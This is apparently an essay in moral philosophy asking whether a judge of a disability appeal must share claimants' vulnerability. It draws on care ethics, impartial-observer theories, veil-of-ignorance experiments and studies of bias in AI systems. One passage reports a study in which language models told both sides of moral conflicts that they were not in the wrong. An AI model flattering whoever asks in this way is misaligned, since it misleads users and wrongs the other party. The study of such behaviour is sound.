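Care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that took shape in the 1980s, is the obvious place to look for an argument. It starts from the relationships in which people look after one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells an early example from the psychologist Carol Gilligan. Researchers asked two children whether a man called Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. Jake treated the question as a calculation in which life outweighs property. Amy worried that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife with a new problem, and she thought the druggist would help if someone explained the situation. Gilligan argued that Amy's way of thinking was as legitimate as Jake's.

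Nel Noddings built a moral theory on such relationships in her 1984 book *Caring*. The carer attends to another person on that person's own terms and puts her own motives aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noddings traces ethical action to a natural feeling for others and to the memory of having been cared for. Her theory therefore does require the carer to have once been dependent. Every human judge meets this condition because everyone was once a baby, but a language model doesn't. However, Noddings is explaining where the motive to care comes from, so her account gives a reason to doubt that a machine would care about Mrs Hallam, not a reason to doubt its standing to judge her.

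Noddings also gives the person who receives care a say in whether it counts as care. Bennett (2023) explains in *Degrees of Care* that Noddings calls a relation caring if and only if one person cares for the other and the other recognises it. The philosopher Eva Kittay agrees, and compares care to a cure, which a doctor hasn't achieved until the patient is well. Bennett replies that doctors can cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without his ever knowing it, and prefers to speak of better and worse care.

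In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) writes as the mother of Sesha, who at forty could not speak or read and needed help with everything, and who loved music and bathing. Kittay argues that dependence is a phase of every life. People who need no care today are still vulnerable because, as the University of Waterloo's *Kittay’s critique of Rawls* puts it, bodies and minds are fragile. Caring for someone adds another vulnerability, because the carer's welfare then depends on the other person's. If Mrs Hallam's sister gives up shifts to help her wash, refusing the benefit also harms the sister. Kittay calls this care dependency work and thinks society should support the people who do it.

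Kittay sees this further vulnerability as a consequence of caring, not a qualification that carers need. She has never had Sesha's disabilities, but is presumably entitled to speak about Sesha's needs because she has looked after her for forty years. This is awkward for a strict version of the authority claim, because anyone who fully shared Sesha's condition would be unable to speak for her.

The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, which a disability benefit can illustrate. Politicians notice that pain stops some people working (caring about), and a department accepts responsibility for them (taking care of). Somebody then provides the help (care-giving), and the claimant's response shows whether it met her need (care-receiving). Tronto matches these phases with attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A carer could have all four qualities without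 needing care herself. But Tronto warns about "privileged irresponsibility", in which well-off people pay others to do the caring and never find out whether they do it well. An agency that ignored what happened to the people it refused would fit this description, whether it handed its appeals to a model or to exhausted officials.

Robert Goodin states a simpler principle in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). If one person's interests depend heavily on what another does, the second has a special responsibility to protect them, whether or not she ever promised to. If only one woman on a beach can reach a drowning child, she has to try. It would be absurd to excuse her because she herself couldn't drown, since that would, if anything, make her better suited to the rescue. On Goodin's principle, the agency has a duty to Mrs Hallam because of its power over her income, whether or not anyone at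 the agency could end up in her position.

Alasdair MacIntyre comes closest to asking for a vulnerable judge. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he argues that people learn to reason about what is good only through years of care and correction, and that even as adults they need friends and colleagues to catch their mistakes. He describes "virtues of acknowledged dependence", which include giving without calculating the return and receiving without resentment. People who imagine that they are self-sufficient lack these virtues and are likely to misjudge people who plainly depend on others. That would be a good reason to worry about Judge Brandt if he credited his health to his own good habits. The argument applies less clearly to a judge that was never a child, because MacIntyre is criticising people who deny a dependence they actually have.

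Care ethics therefore mostly derives the obligation to help from the vulnerability of the person who needs it. To show that the person judging must also be vulnerable, we would need an argument about what gives someone's moral judgments authority.

### Adam and the app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) bases an argument of this kind on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another decade in reduced health. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack left no instructions. He spent his career arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, but in his private life he often put his family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do.

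Sparrow imagines that a friend tells Adam about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. The app can predict very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam types in the details of his situation, does what the app suggests and sleeps easily that night. Sparrow thinks Adam has gone wrong whatever the app suggested, so he doesn't say what the suggestion was.

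The first part of the argument is that moral problems belong to particular people, so nobody else can take over Adam's decision about his father. Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good garage decide what is wrong with his car. Somebody else could do Brian's sum for him, and nobody would call either man shallow for relying on such help. If the advice turns out to be wrong, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they did the sensible thing. Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision.

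The second part concerns advice. Sparrow accepts that Adam may ask for it, and thinks the most valuable advice would come from someone who had faced a similar choice. Following Gaita, he says that some people have "something to say" on a subject and others don't, even if they use the same words, because of the lives they have led and how seriously they speak. A thought that is profound when a wise person expresses it can be banal when printed on a tea towel.

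In the last part, Sparrow argues that a machine has no life that could show it understands what Adam is facing, and no face or voice from which Adam could tell whether it was serious. He concludes that it cannot stand behind its words. He writes, "Wise machines cannot distinguish themselves from foolish machines", so he thinks neither description applies. He also struggles to imagine a machine feeling remorse, because we would have to make sense of guilt blighting its life, or of forgiveness transforming it, and be able to tell real remorse from pretence. Unlike Véliz, who starts from whether machines feel anything, Sparrow starts from what we could recognise in their lives and bodies.

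The first part applies to human advisers as well as machines. Adam would have been just as foolish to follow a panel of living professors without thinking, and pessimists about moral testimony would object to both for much the same reason. A machine that is always available may make the habit worse. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the risk that people who take moral advice from machines will lose skills of their own.

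Adam's problem doesn't closely resemble a tribunal's, either. The decision is Adam's because Zack is his father, but Mrs Hallam's appeal might reach Brandt only because he was free on Thursday, and ideally another judge would decide it the same way. Sparrow could answer that once Brandt has the case, he is the one who will bear any remorse for wrongly refusing the appeal. But being responsible for the ruling doesn't make the right ruling depend on who Brandt is.

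Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam knows his father better than anyone else does, but he is too distressed to decide and time is running out. He asks Hal, which has the best information about what he values. This seems much less foolish than using the first app. But Hal is predicting what Adam would choose, which is the sort of factual help that Sparrow already allows. If Adam's values were selfish, Hal could predict his choice perfectly and the choice would still be wrong.

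### Advice without a face

In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller objects that we often judge writers wise or compassionate without seeing them. Sparrow can reply that readers are still responding to the life a writer has lived. Karl Marlantes's book about war has authority because he fought in one. Many readers would feel cheated if they learned that he had spent those years in an office, even though the text would be the same.

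This reply works for memoirs, but it makes Sparrow's comparison look odd. He says that a machine can advise people only as a book can, by giving them information about the formal structure of ethics, but some books, including memoirs, offer far more than that. A model that showed Adam what three named people had written after deciding about a parent's life support would be passing on advice based on their own experience. If it blended thousands of such accounts into one paragraph, Adam could no longer tell whose experience he was relying on, or whether that person had regretted the decision.

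Møller also describes a fully paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine. The veteran has no expressive face or tone of voice, yet he might give excellent moral advice. Sparrow would probably reply that the veteran has lived a human life, that other people knew him before his injury, and that we can easily imagine his remorse. This is plausible, but it means that an adviser doesn't need an expressive body at the time of speaking, and that we can sometimes tell from words alone whether somebody is serious. The argument then rests mainly on the life the adviser has lived, and much less on the adviser's face.

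Another of Møller's examples is Henry, a shy churchgoer with a stutter and superb judgment on questions of Christian morality. Few people know about his judgment, and he advises only his family, who usually follow what he says. Møller concludes that good judgment is what matters and authority is dispensable. The example damages Sparrow's position less than Møller thinks, because Sparrow could say that Henry has authority with his family, who know how he has lived. But it does cast doubt on Sparrow's claim that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. Henry's relatives may not have calculated anything, but they have presumably noticed that his advice tends to be good.

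An argument can also be sound no matter who makes it. Suppose the app points out to Adam that Zack always favoured his family in practice, so his published views may be poor evidence of what he would want now. Adam should consider this wherever it comes from. Gogoshin similarly says she might take a message on a tea towel seriously while knowing nothing about who put it there. Sparrow largely concedes this. He accepts that anyone can deliver "theoretical" advice and that its value doesn't depend on the source, but he complains that it too often fails to move people.

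For Adam, that may be a defect. He needs to feel what is at stake, and someone who has sat beside a dying parent may be able to help him feel it. Brandt needs this less, because he has to rule on the appeal whether or not he is moved. If a model flags a contradiction between the assessor's note and the doctor's letter, he can check the file.

Remorse is harder to replace. Gogoshin observes that remorse punishes bad conduct in people and helps to reform it, but suggests that a machine might detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. Developers can correct a model that has refused the wrong claims, but Mrs Hallam might still want somebody to be sorry. A human judge might not be sorry either, though this would count against his moral authority, not his legal authority.

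### Answering for a decision

Sparrow later made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on faces, in *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025). The paper starts from the widely shared view that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, and adds the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and acting on it. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, doesn't really mean it. If machines cannot take on such commitments, they cannot testify. Their outputs may still track the facts, like the squawks of a parrot trained to respond to red things, but a person has to vouch for them.

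On this view, Brandt could use a model's summary of the medical evidence if he or someone else answered for it. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person can sometimes vouch for a machine after observing its reliability over time, without fully knowing how it works. It is harder to say who could vouch for a moral recommendation, given Sparrow's earlier view that nobody can calculate reliability in ethics. Sparrow and Flenady also worry about holding people responsible for outputs they had no means of checking. An official who has to approve two hundred of a model's decisions in a day has no means of checking them. If Mrs Hallam asks him why she lost, his reliance on the model might excuse him, but it wouldn't justify the refusal.

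Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explains why she may demand a justification at all. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that the world would be better without it. That would give a reason to act to him and to anyone else who could move him. If you instead demanded that he get off, you would be claiming the authority to hold him to something he owes you, and treating him as someone able to recognise the claim and answer for himself. Darwall argues that moral obligation consists of demands like this, which people make of one another as mutually accountable members of a moral community.

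Mrs Hallam's appeal fits this description. She is telling the agency that it owes her a benefit, or at least a proper hearing, and she expects a reply from somebody who can recognise the claim. If a language model cannot hold itself to anything, resenting its refusal makes little more sense than resenting a locked door, though she can still resent the people who put the model there.

Darwall, however, requires accountability, not a vulnerable body. An angel that nothing could hurt would qualify if it could recognise a demand, give reasons and accept blame. His view therefore gives little support to the idea that a judge must share claimants' vulnerability. It also accounts poorly for obligations to people like Sesha, who may be unable to make or answer demands. Her mother can make claims for her, but care ethicists would say that Sesha's need already creates the obligation.

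Whether a machine could ever become accountable depends partly on what accountability is. Tigard asks whether responsibility is a fact about an agent or depends on how others react to it. If it depends on reactions, a change in how people treat machines might affect whether they are accountable. *Asymmetric Communication* treats accountability as a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction a participant, who then bears the consequences. On this view, no test of a model's abilities could show that it is accountable, though the paper leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

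At most, these arguments give Mrs Hallam a reason to insist that a person decide her appeal and answer for the result. They don't make that person's verdict more likely to be correct. If Judge Brandt rejects her appeal and a language model finds a flaw in his reasoning, she can use its argument in her next appeal, and the higher court will have to decide whether the argument is good.

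## The case for a judge with nothing at stake

Suppose Mrs Hallam's sister offered to hear the appeal. She has watched the pain for six years, cares what happens, and would have to answer to Mrs Hallam afterwards. Despite her experience, concern and accountability, no tribunal would accept her, because she wants one side to win. It would reject the agency's finance director for the same reason. Philosophers who start from cases like these look for a judge with no stake in the outcome. They disagree about what else the judge should lack, and most of them let the judge keep more than their critics suppose.

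### Sympathy without favourites

David Hume thought that moral judgment begins with sympathy, by which he meant catching other people's feelings. We catch them more easily from people who are close to us or like us, so we would seldom agree if everyone judged by raw sympathy. In the last book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume points out that a man may feel more warmly towards his loyal servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about, without thinking the servant has the finer character. The man allows for the distance, as he does when a faraway house looks small. Hume describes this as taking up a common point of view. The judge sets aside his own interests and attachments, and sympathises with those who deal with the person he is judging.

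In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith calls this judge the impartial spectator, an imagined bystander who knows the facts and takes no side. Smith describes a European who would lie awake if he knew he was about to lose his little finger, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed up China. The same man would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save his finger. Smith thinks kindness is too weak to explain this horror, and that the man feels it because he has learned to see himself as a spectator would, as one person among many.

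The spectator still feels, but only what he can imagine feeling in the other person's place. Smith thought this works badly for bodily pain, which the imagination can hardly reproduce. He remarked that losing a leg is a worse misfortune than losing a lover, but would make a ridiculous tragedy. He concluded that we are right to admire people who bear pain quietly. Such a spectator might admire Mrs Hallam for sitting still for forty minutes and give her pain far too little weight, even if he had no prejudice against her.

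### An observer who must imagine everything

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth used the spectator to define rightness. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain favourable way. This observer knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal person. By "disinterested" and "dispassionate", Firth means only that the observer has no interests or passions directed at particular people or things. It can still want suffering to end, but it cannot want Mrs Hallam to win just because of who she is.

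Firth added that the observer must be "omnipercipient", able to imagine every fact as vividly as if it were perceiving them all. People who know the facts may still fail to picture them, so knowledge alone is not enough. Firth's judge therefore has no stake, but needs much of what experience is supposed to provide. If Lewis is right that people can imagine an experience only after having it or something like it, then a being that had never felt anything could not be an ideal observer, however neutral. Judge Adair would come closer than a language model to Firth's standard of imagination, though the model might have less to gain than she does.

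The two requirements can also conflict in practice. Somebody who vividly imagined six years of Mrs Hallam's pain would probably find it upsetting, and the more distressed viewers in Israelashvili and colleagues' experiments tended to make larger errors. Firth could stipulate that his observer copes with this distress, but a tribunal has to find a person who can.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

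The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls tried to get impartiality without relying on sympathy. They imagined a chooser who may be selfish but doesn't know who they will turn out to be.

In papers from 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi imagined someone making a choice who has an equal chance of being each person it affects, and who would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If there are n people and u_i measures how well things go for person i, the chooser's expected result is (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)/n, so a rational chooser picks the option with the highest average.

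In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls hides more. His choosers do not know their class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life, and they cannot work out the odds of being anyone in particular. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. Rawls thinks that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everybody. They would then allow inequalities only if these were, in the words that *Cultural theory and political philosophy* quotes, "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" and if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions. Applied to a single choice, this becomes a rule to pick the option under which the worst-off person does best. (Rawls compared people's shares of goods such as income, not how happy they were, so the example below simplifies him.)

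Suppose an agency must choose between two policies that affect three people. Policy A refuses most claimants whose scans show nothing and keeps taxes low. Policy B pays more of these claimants. The scores show how well each person's life goes, and a score below zero means the life goes very badly.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 20 |
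| Policy B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 | 50 |
| Policy A, if the judge has misjudged the third person's pain | 90 | 90 | −30 | 50 | −30 |

Harsanyi's rule selects A and the worst-off rule selects B. Both rules are impartial, since neither choice would change if the three people swapped places. Impartiality therefore doesn't determine how much one person's loss should count against other people's gains.

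Harsanyi thought the worst-off rule absurdly cautious. A New Yorker who followed it would take a tedious, badly paid job at home over an excellent one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls agreed that it is a bad rule for everyday decisions. He defended it for a choice in which people cannot estimate the odds, care little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with a life they could hardly accept. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* instead attributes the caution of Rawls's choosers to pessimism and a dislike of risk.

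The last row of the table is a problem for any impartial judge. If the third person is Mrs Hallam, and the judge scored her life under policy A at 20 when the true figure was −30, B has the higher average after all, as it does whenever her true score is below −10. The judge favoured nobody and applied the rule correctly, but chose wrongly because he did not know how bad her pain was.

The worst-off rule gives the same answer either way here, but it isn't safer in general. If Mrs Hallam's score under policy B should have been 10 instead of 50, the rule would switch to A. The rule depends entirely on the score of whoever is worst off, who may be the person whose life the judge finds hardest to imagine.

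Rawls thought people should lift the veil of ignorance in stages as they move from choosing principles to writing laws, and that a judge applying the law to a particular case should know all the facts. On his view, the veil could help in writing the agency's rules, but Brandt needs to hear about Mrs Hallam's back.

A partial veil could still be useful in a tribunal. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* takes Rawls's idea as one inspiration for hiding biasing information from people, institutions and machines. A clerk could remove Mrs Hallam's name and address from the file. Her age and her years in a laundry might also prejudice a judge, but they are relevant to what other work she could do. Somebody has to see the whole file to decide what is relevant before anything can be hidden.

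### What people choose behind a veil

The clearest support for the veil comes from experiments that use it to change people's minds. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used a dilemma in which pushing a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley would save five others. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want for their own sake. They would have a five in six chance of living if the man was pushed, and a one in six chance if he was not. When they then judged the ordinary version, they approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

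The exercise also affected real donations. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020), participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure two blind people in India or to another that would cure one in America. Those who had first imagined having a two-in-three chance of being one of the people in India were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

Huang and colleagues tested whether any exercise with probabilities would have had the same effect. They asked 735 people about a driverless car that could kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians. One group imagined having a 90% chance of being a pedestrian, as an equal chance of being each person implies. The other imagined a 90% chance of being the passenger. The first group was more willing to have the car sacrifice its passenger, which the researchers attribute to impartial thinking. But self-interest also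 gave the first group a reason to sacrifice the passenger and the second a reason not to. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, report a similar criticism, that such uneven odds invite people to be selfish.

This criticism doesn't undermine the exercise as a test of Harsanyi's idea, because his chooser is meant to be selfish. It is a stronger objection to Greene, Huang and Bazerman's conclusion in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the findings support theories which judge acts by their consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others already knows that most of the six would want it done.

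The evidence that the exercise reduces self-serving bias is stronger. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, only 33% of American participants aged 60 or over who answered without the exercise thought it acceptable for a doctor to give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived first. Among those who first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient, 62% did. The exercise made much less difference to younger participants' views. The older group had only 110 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

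None of this tests Rawls's concern for the worst-off, because somebody dies on the footbridge whatever happens and the worst-off person does equally badly under both options. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which that concern makes a difference to the choice. The researchers recruited 2,508 people to play a game about harvesting trees, with a bonus for each tree. Every player belonged to a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant would help some of them. Participants chose the assistant's principle, which was either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had dense fields. Some chose before learning which field was theirs and others afterwards.

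In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the disadvantaged. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study, which was small, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two large ones. In the second study, the researchers later gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose by that principle, 66% of the veil group kept it, compared with 30% of the others.

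Weidinger and colleagues think the veil of ignorance works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have picked a principle for another reason and then described it as fair.

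The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also account for some of the veil's effect in the other studies. In the fifth study, participants saw the principles labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", with charts of their results, and the veil had no significant effect. However, that study had 235 participants and could have missed a modest effect.

Bruno and colleagues offered participants both rules at once. They told 239 Italians that a driverless car was about to hit three pedestrians, and that they might be the passenger or any of the pedestrians. One manoeuvre gave three of the four people a 99% chance of survival and the fourth a 1% chance, for an average of 74.5%. Another gave chances of 42%, 38%, 38% and 90%, which average 52% but leave nobody below 38%. A third manoeuvre saved the passenger and one pedestrian.

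When participants saw only the percentages, 64% chose the best average and 33% the best minimum. When they also saw which chance belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian, the figures were 52% and 42%. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought the first version was closer to Rawls's veil. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, so the change may have come from answering twice. Removing the veil had a much larger effect. Once participants knew their role, 72% of the pedestrians but only 28% of the passengers chose the manoeuvre that would probably kill the passenger.

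A stake does distort judgment, and hiding it helps, but people who cannot see their own stake still disagree about the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues mention some earlier experiments that found support for a compromise, which is to guarantee everyone a minimum and maximise the total above it. This compromise would rule out policy A if the minimum were 40 and select it if the minimum were 15, so people would still have to agree on the minimum. The participants who were deciding about trees or chances of survival also had exact numbers, so none of them could make the mistake of scoring Mrs Hallam's −30 as 20.

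### An artificial moral adviser

A machine might come closer to Firth's observer than any person can. In "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and could process more information than a human brain can. Unlike Firth's observer, it would work from the user's own principles instead of declaring what is right for everybody. A woman who wanted her donations to relieve as much pain as possible could use it to compare charities, and might learn that the one she has supported for years does little for anyone in pain. She could then change her donation or revise her principle.

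Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such an adviser respects people's autonomy, because they choose its values and can reject its advice. That is plausible for a donor spending her own money. But the two sides in a tribunal have different values, and whoever configures the adviser decides which values it applies. If the agency configured it, the software would advance the agency's interests despite having none of its own. Parliament could supply the principles instead, but then the software would be helping to apply the law, as Judge Brandt already does.

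The similarities to Firth's ideal observer that Giubilini and Savulescu emphasise also leave out the hardest one to achieve, vivid imagination. An adviser that felt nothing would have to rely on patients' reports instead. If those reports, or the scores an agency derives from them, understate how bad Mrs Hallam's kind of pain is, the adviser will repeat the mistake in the table every time.

### Objections to impartiality

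In "The Impracticality of Impartiality" (1989), Marilyn Friedman argues that philosophers tell us to become impartial by imagining ourselves in everybody's place, or by forgetting who we are, but give us no way to check whether we have succeeded. A judge with a poor imagination will not notice what they have failed to imagine. Friedman recommends looking for particular biases that people can name, and talking to others who may see the ones we miss.

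This advice suits machines well. Researchers can give a model the same file a thousand times and change only the claimant's name. They could not do that with Brandt, who would remember the first hearing. This test finds only biases that someone thought to test for, so Friedman would still want other people to help decide what to test.

Iris Marion Young makes a more political objection in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She argues that nobody can step outside every point of view, and that the view that passes for neutral usually belongs to the dominant group. Officials who claim to be impartial can then tell the people they govern that they needn't be consulted. Neuman hopes that models might reach a "view from everywhere", but concedes a related point about Rawls, that someone told to forget race may also be told to forget what racism does.

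A defender of impartiality can reply that Young's complaint relies on impartiality itself. Passing off one group's outlook as everybody's is wrong because it favours that group. Firth's observer also would not have to forget anything about racism, since it must imagine all of it. I think the reply succeeds against the claim that impartiality is a bad ideal, but it does not answer Young's point about officials. Officials are not ideal observers, and an agency that calls its software neutral may use the word to avoid listening to claimants.

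Bernard Williams attacks the idea that people should be impartial in their own lives. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discusses a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had what Williams calls "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she is his wife.

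Brian Barry replied in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) that impartiality is a test for a society's rules, not for everything people do under them. Impartial rules can let a man favour his wife. This covers what the husband may do, but Williams was more concerned with what he thinks when he does it. Neither point justifies bias in a judge. If Mrs Hallam were Brandt's wife, he would have to hand the case to somebody else. Williams's objection applies more strongly to an artificial adviser for private life. The adviser might correctly tell a man that, by his own values, he should visit his mother in hospital, but she might still mind that he had asked.

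### Whether language models treat the parties alike

A model with nothing to gain from a dispute can still favour whoever is asking. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models accounts of moral conflicts written from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. A tribunal could reduce this partiality by submitting both sides' arguments together, but an official who entered only the agency's account might get an answer that favours the agency.

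Models can also favour one kind of person over another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* asked models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, most people chose the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. Whether this makes the model partial depends on whether dependents should matter. The preference looks like a prejudice against parents, but a defender could say that every patient's life counts equally and that dependents are irrelevant.

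The models were also much more uniform than people. Across fourteen such choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The models seldom chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option. Consistency is usually a virtue in a judge, but if two patients have equally strong claims, a model that always breaks the tie the same way leaves one of them with no chance, when a coin toss would have given both an equal chance.

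Neuman and colleagues suggest that the liberal political lean they found in most models may resemble the effect of Rawls's veil of ignorance, since the models don't answer from a personal identity or interest. But the veil also hides a person's idea of a good life, and these models seem to have kept something like one. On a ten-question scale that covers care for the poor and government waste, GPT-4o gave the liberal answer every time, while Meta AI's answers balanced out to a score of zero. Two models with equally little at stake might therefore give different advice on how generous disability benefits should be.

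It is hard to put a model behind a veil of ignorance. It was never going to be one of the three people in the table, so telling it that it doesn't know which of them it will be hides nothing. The instruction may still change its answer, by prompting it to write as people do when they discuss fairness. Neuman proposes varying the odds given to the model, to see whether its choices depend on the odds or only on the word "fairness". The tribunal could run a simpler check on Mrs Hallam's appeal by submitting her file to the model twice, reversing the order of the two sides' arguments the second time.

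## AI systems deciding whether to believe marginalized people

A model that treated Mrs Hallam and the agency alike could still decide her appeal wrongly if it didn't believe her. Her scans show nothing, so much of the evidence for her pain is her own account. Judges have always had to decide how far to trust such claimants. AI systems that score patients, summarise interviews or pick out claims for review now do part of that work.

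### Being disbelieved and not being understood

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described testimonial injustice, which wrongs people as knowers by giving them less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) mentions an experiment by King and colleagues in which listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when he gave an alibi in African American English than in standard American English.

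Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's examples include Carmita Wood, who had no term for sexual harassment, and a woman in the 1960s who blamed herself for her misery after giving birth until she heard other women discuss postnatal depression. *Pressing Matters* (Ramsoomair, 2025) connects this to testimonial injustice: people who are not believed get little chance to add to shared concepts, so their experiences stay hard to explain.

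A benefit form can cause a milder version of this problem. Mrs Hallam may be able to describe clearly what the day after a long interview is like, but if the form's only question is how long she can stand, a system that reads only the form will never receive that description.

Credibility excess is the opposite error, giving a speaker or system more credibility than it deserves. Murray-Rust and colleagues think people make this error with language models, partly because they tend to see a machine's output as more objective than a person's word. The philosopher José Medina argues that credibility is comparative, so giving one side too much can harm the other. If an official believes a risk score over Mrs Hallam, it makes little difference to her whether he overrated the score or underrated her testimony.

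### How a system learns to disbelieve

Suppose an agency trains a model on 100 old claims from people whose scans showed nothing. Sixty of them could not work, but the assessors believed only 20 of those 60 and refused everybody else. The agency doesn't know who was telling the truth, so it uses the assessors' decisions as labels, the answers the model learns to give. A model that learns them perfectly will refuse 40 of the 60 people who could not work. The model will still score 100% if the agency checks it against the assessors' decisions.

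*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* objects that a medical system trained on doctors' decisions can perform no better than doctors do now if its developers treat a doctor's assessment as the truth.

A system can also go wrong by relying on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a proxy for their needs. Black patients' treatment had cost less because they had worse access to it, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed without anyone having to suspect them of exaggerating. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version, though they had studied only one algorithm at one medical centre.

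### When the record outweighs the person

Even when a patient gets to speak, a doctor may trust the computer instead. American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and a commercial system called NarxCare turns these records into risk scores. In 2021 *Wired* described a woman called Kathryn, who was in hospital with severe pain when the staff stopped giving her opioids. Her gynaecologist later dropped her as a patient, citing her NarxCare report. Kathryn worked out that the database had probably counted drugs prescribed for her dogs as hers.

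The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi argued in 2023 that such scores can cause both of Fricker's injustices. Doctors may treat the score as more objective than the patient, who cannot examine how the company calculates it. The score also replaces the patient's own account of her pain with the category of "risk".

Kathryn's case doesn't neatly fit Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice, because a mistake about dogs is not a prejudice about who Kathryn is. Prejudice could have come in afterwards if the staff assumed that a patient with a high score would lie about it. Doctors have good reason to check prescription records, since some patients lie and overdoses kill people. But they should ask the patient about what they find, and Kathryn could have told them about the dogs in a minute.

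Letting patients see and correct their records would fix mistakes like this one, but it would do little for a patient whose record is accurate and whose score is high because she has needed strong painkillers for years.

Asylum seekers are especially exposed to this problem, because many have no documents and officials must judge whether their stories are consistent. Britain's Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews. It reported in 2025 that the tool saved 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. If a summary leaves out a man's release from prison, his account of a second arrest will look like a contradiction, and an official may blame him for it. The official can prevent this by reading the whole transcript, but then the tool saves little time.

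Since 2017, Germany's migration office has used software that estimates an applicant's Arabic dialect from a short recording, as evidence of where the applicant comes from. The office has reported an error rate of about 15%. At that rate, the software would contradict about 150 of every 1,000 truthful applicants. A man who grew up near a border, or spent years in a refugee camp, may sound as if he comes from somewhere else.

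*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compares such judgments to a story in the Book of Judges, in which soldiers at a river crossing killed anyone who could not pronounce "shibboleth". The paper is about language models, which can judge people by their dialect even when nobody has asked them to identify it.

### Dialect as a reason for doubt

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models with texts in standard American English and African American English, including one that began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". In imaginary trials where such a text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers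 of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were all positive.

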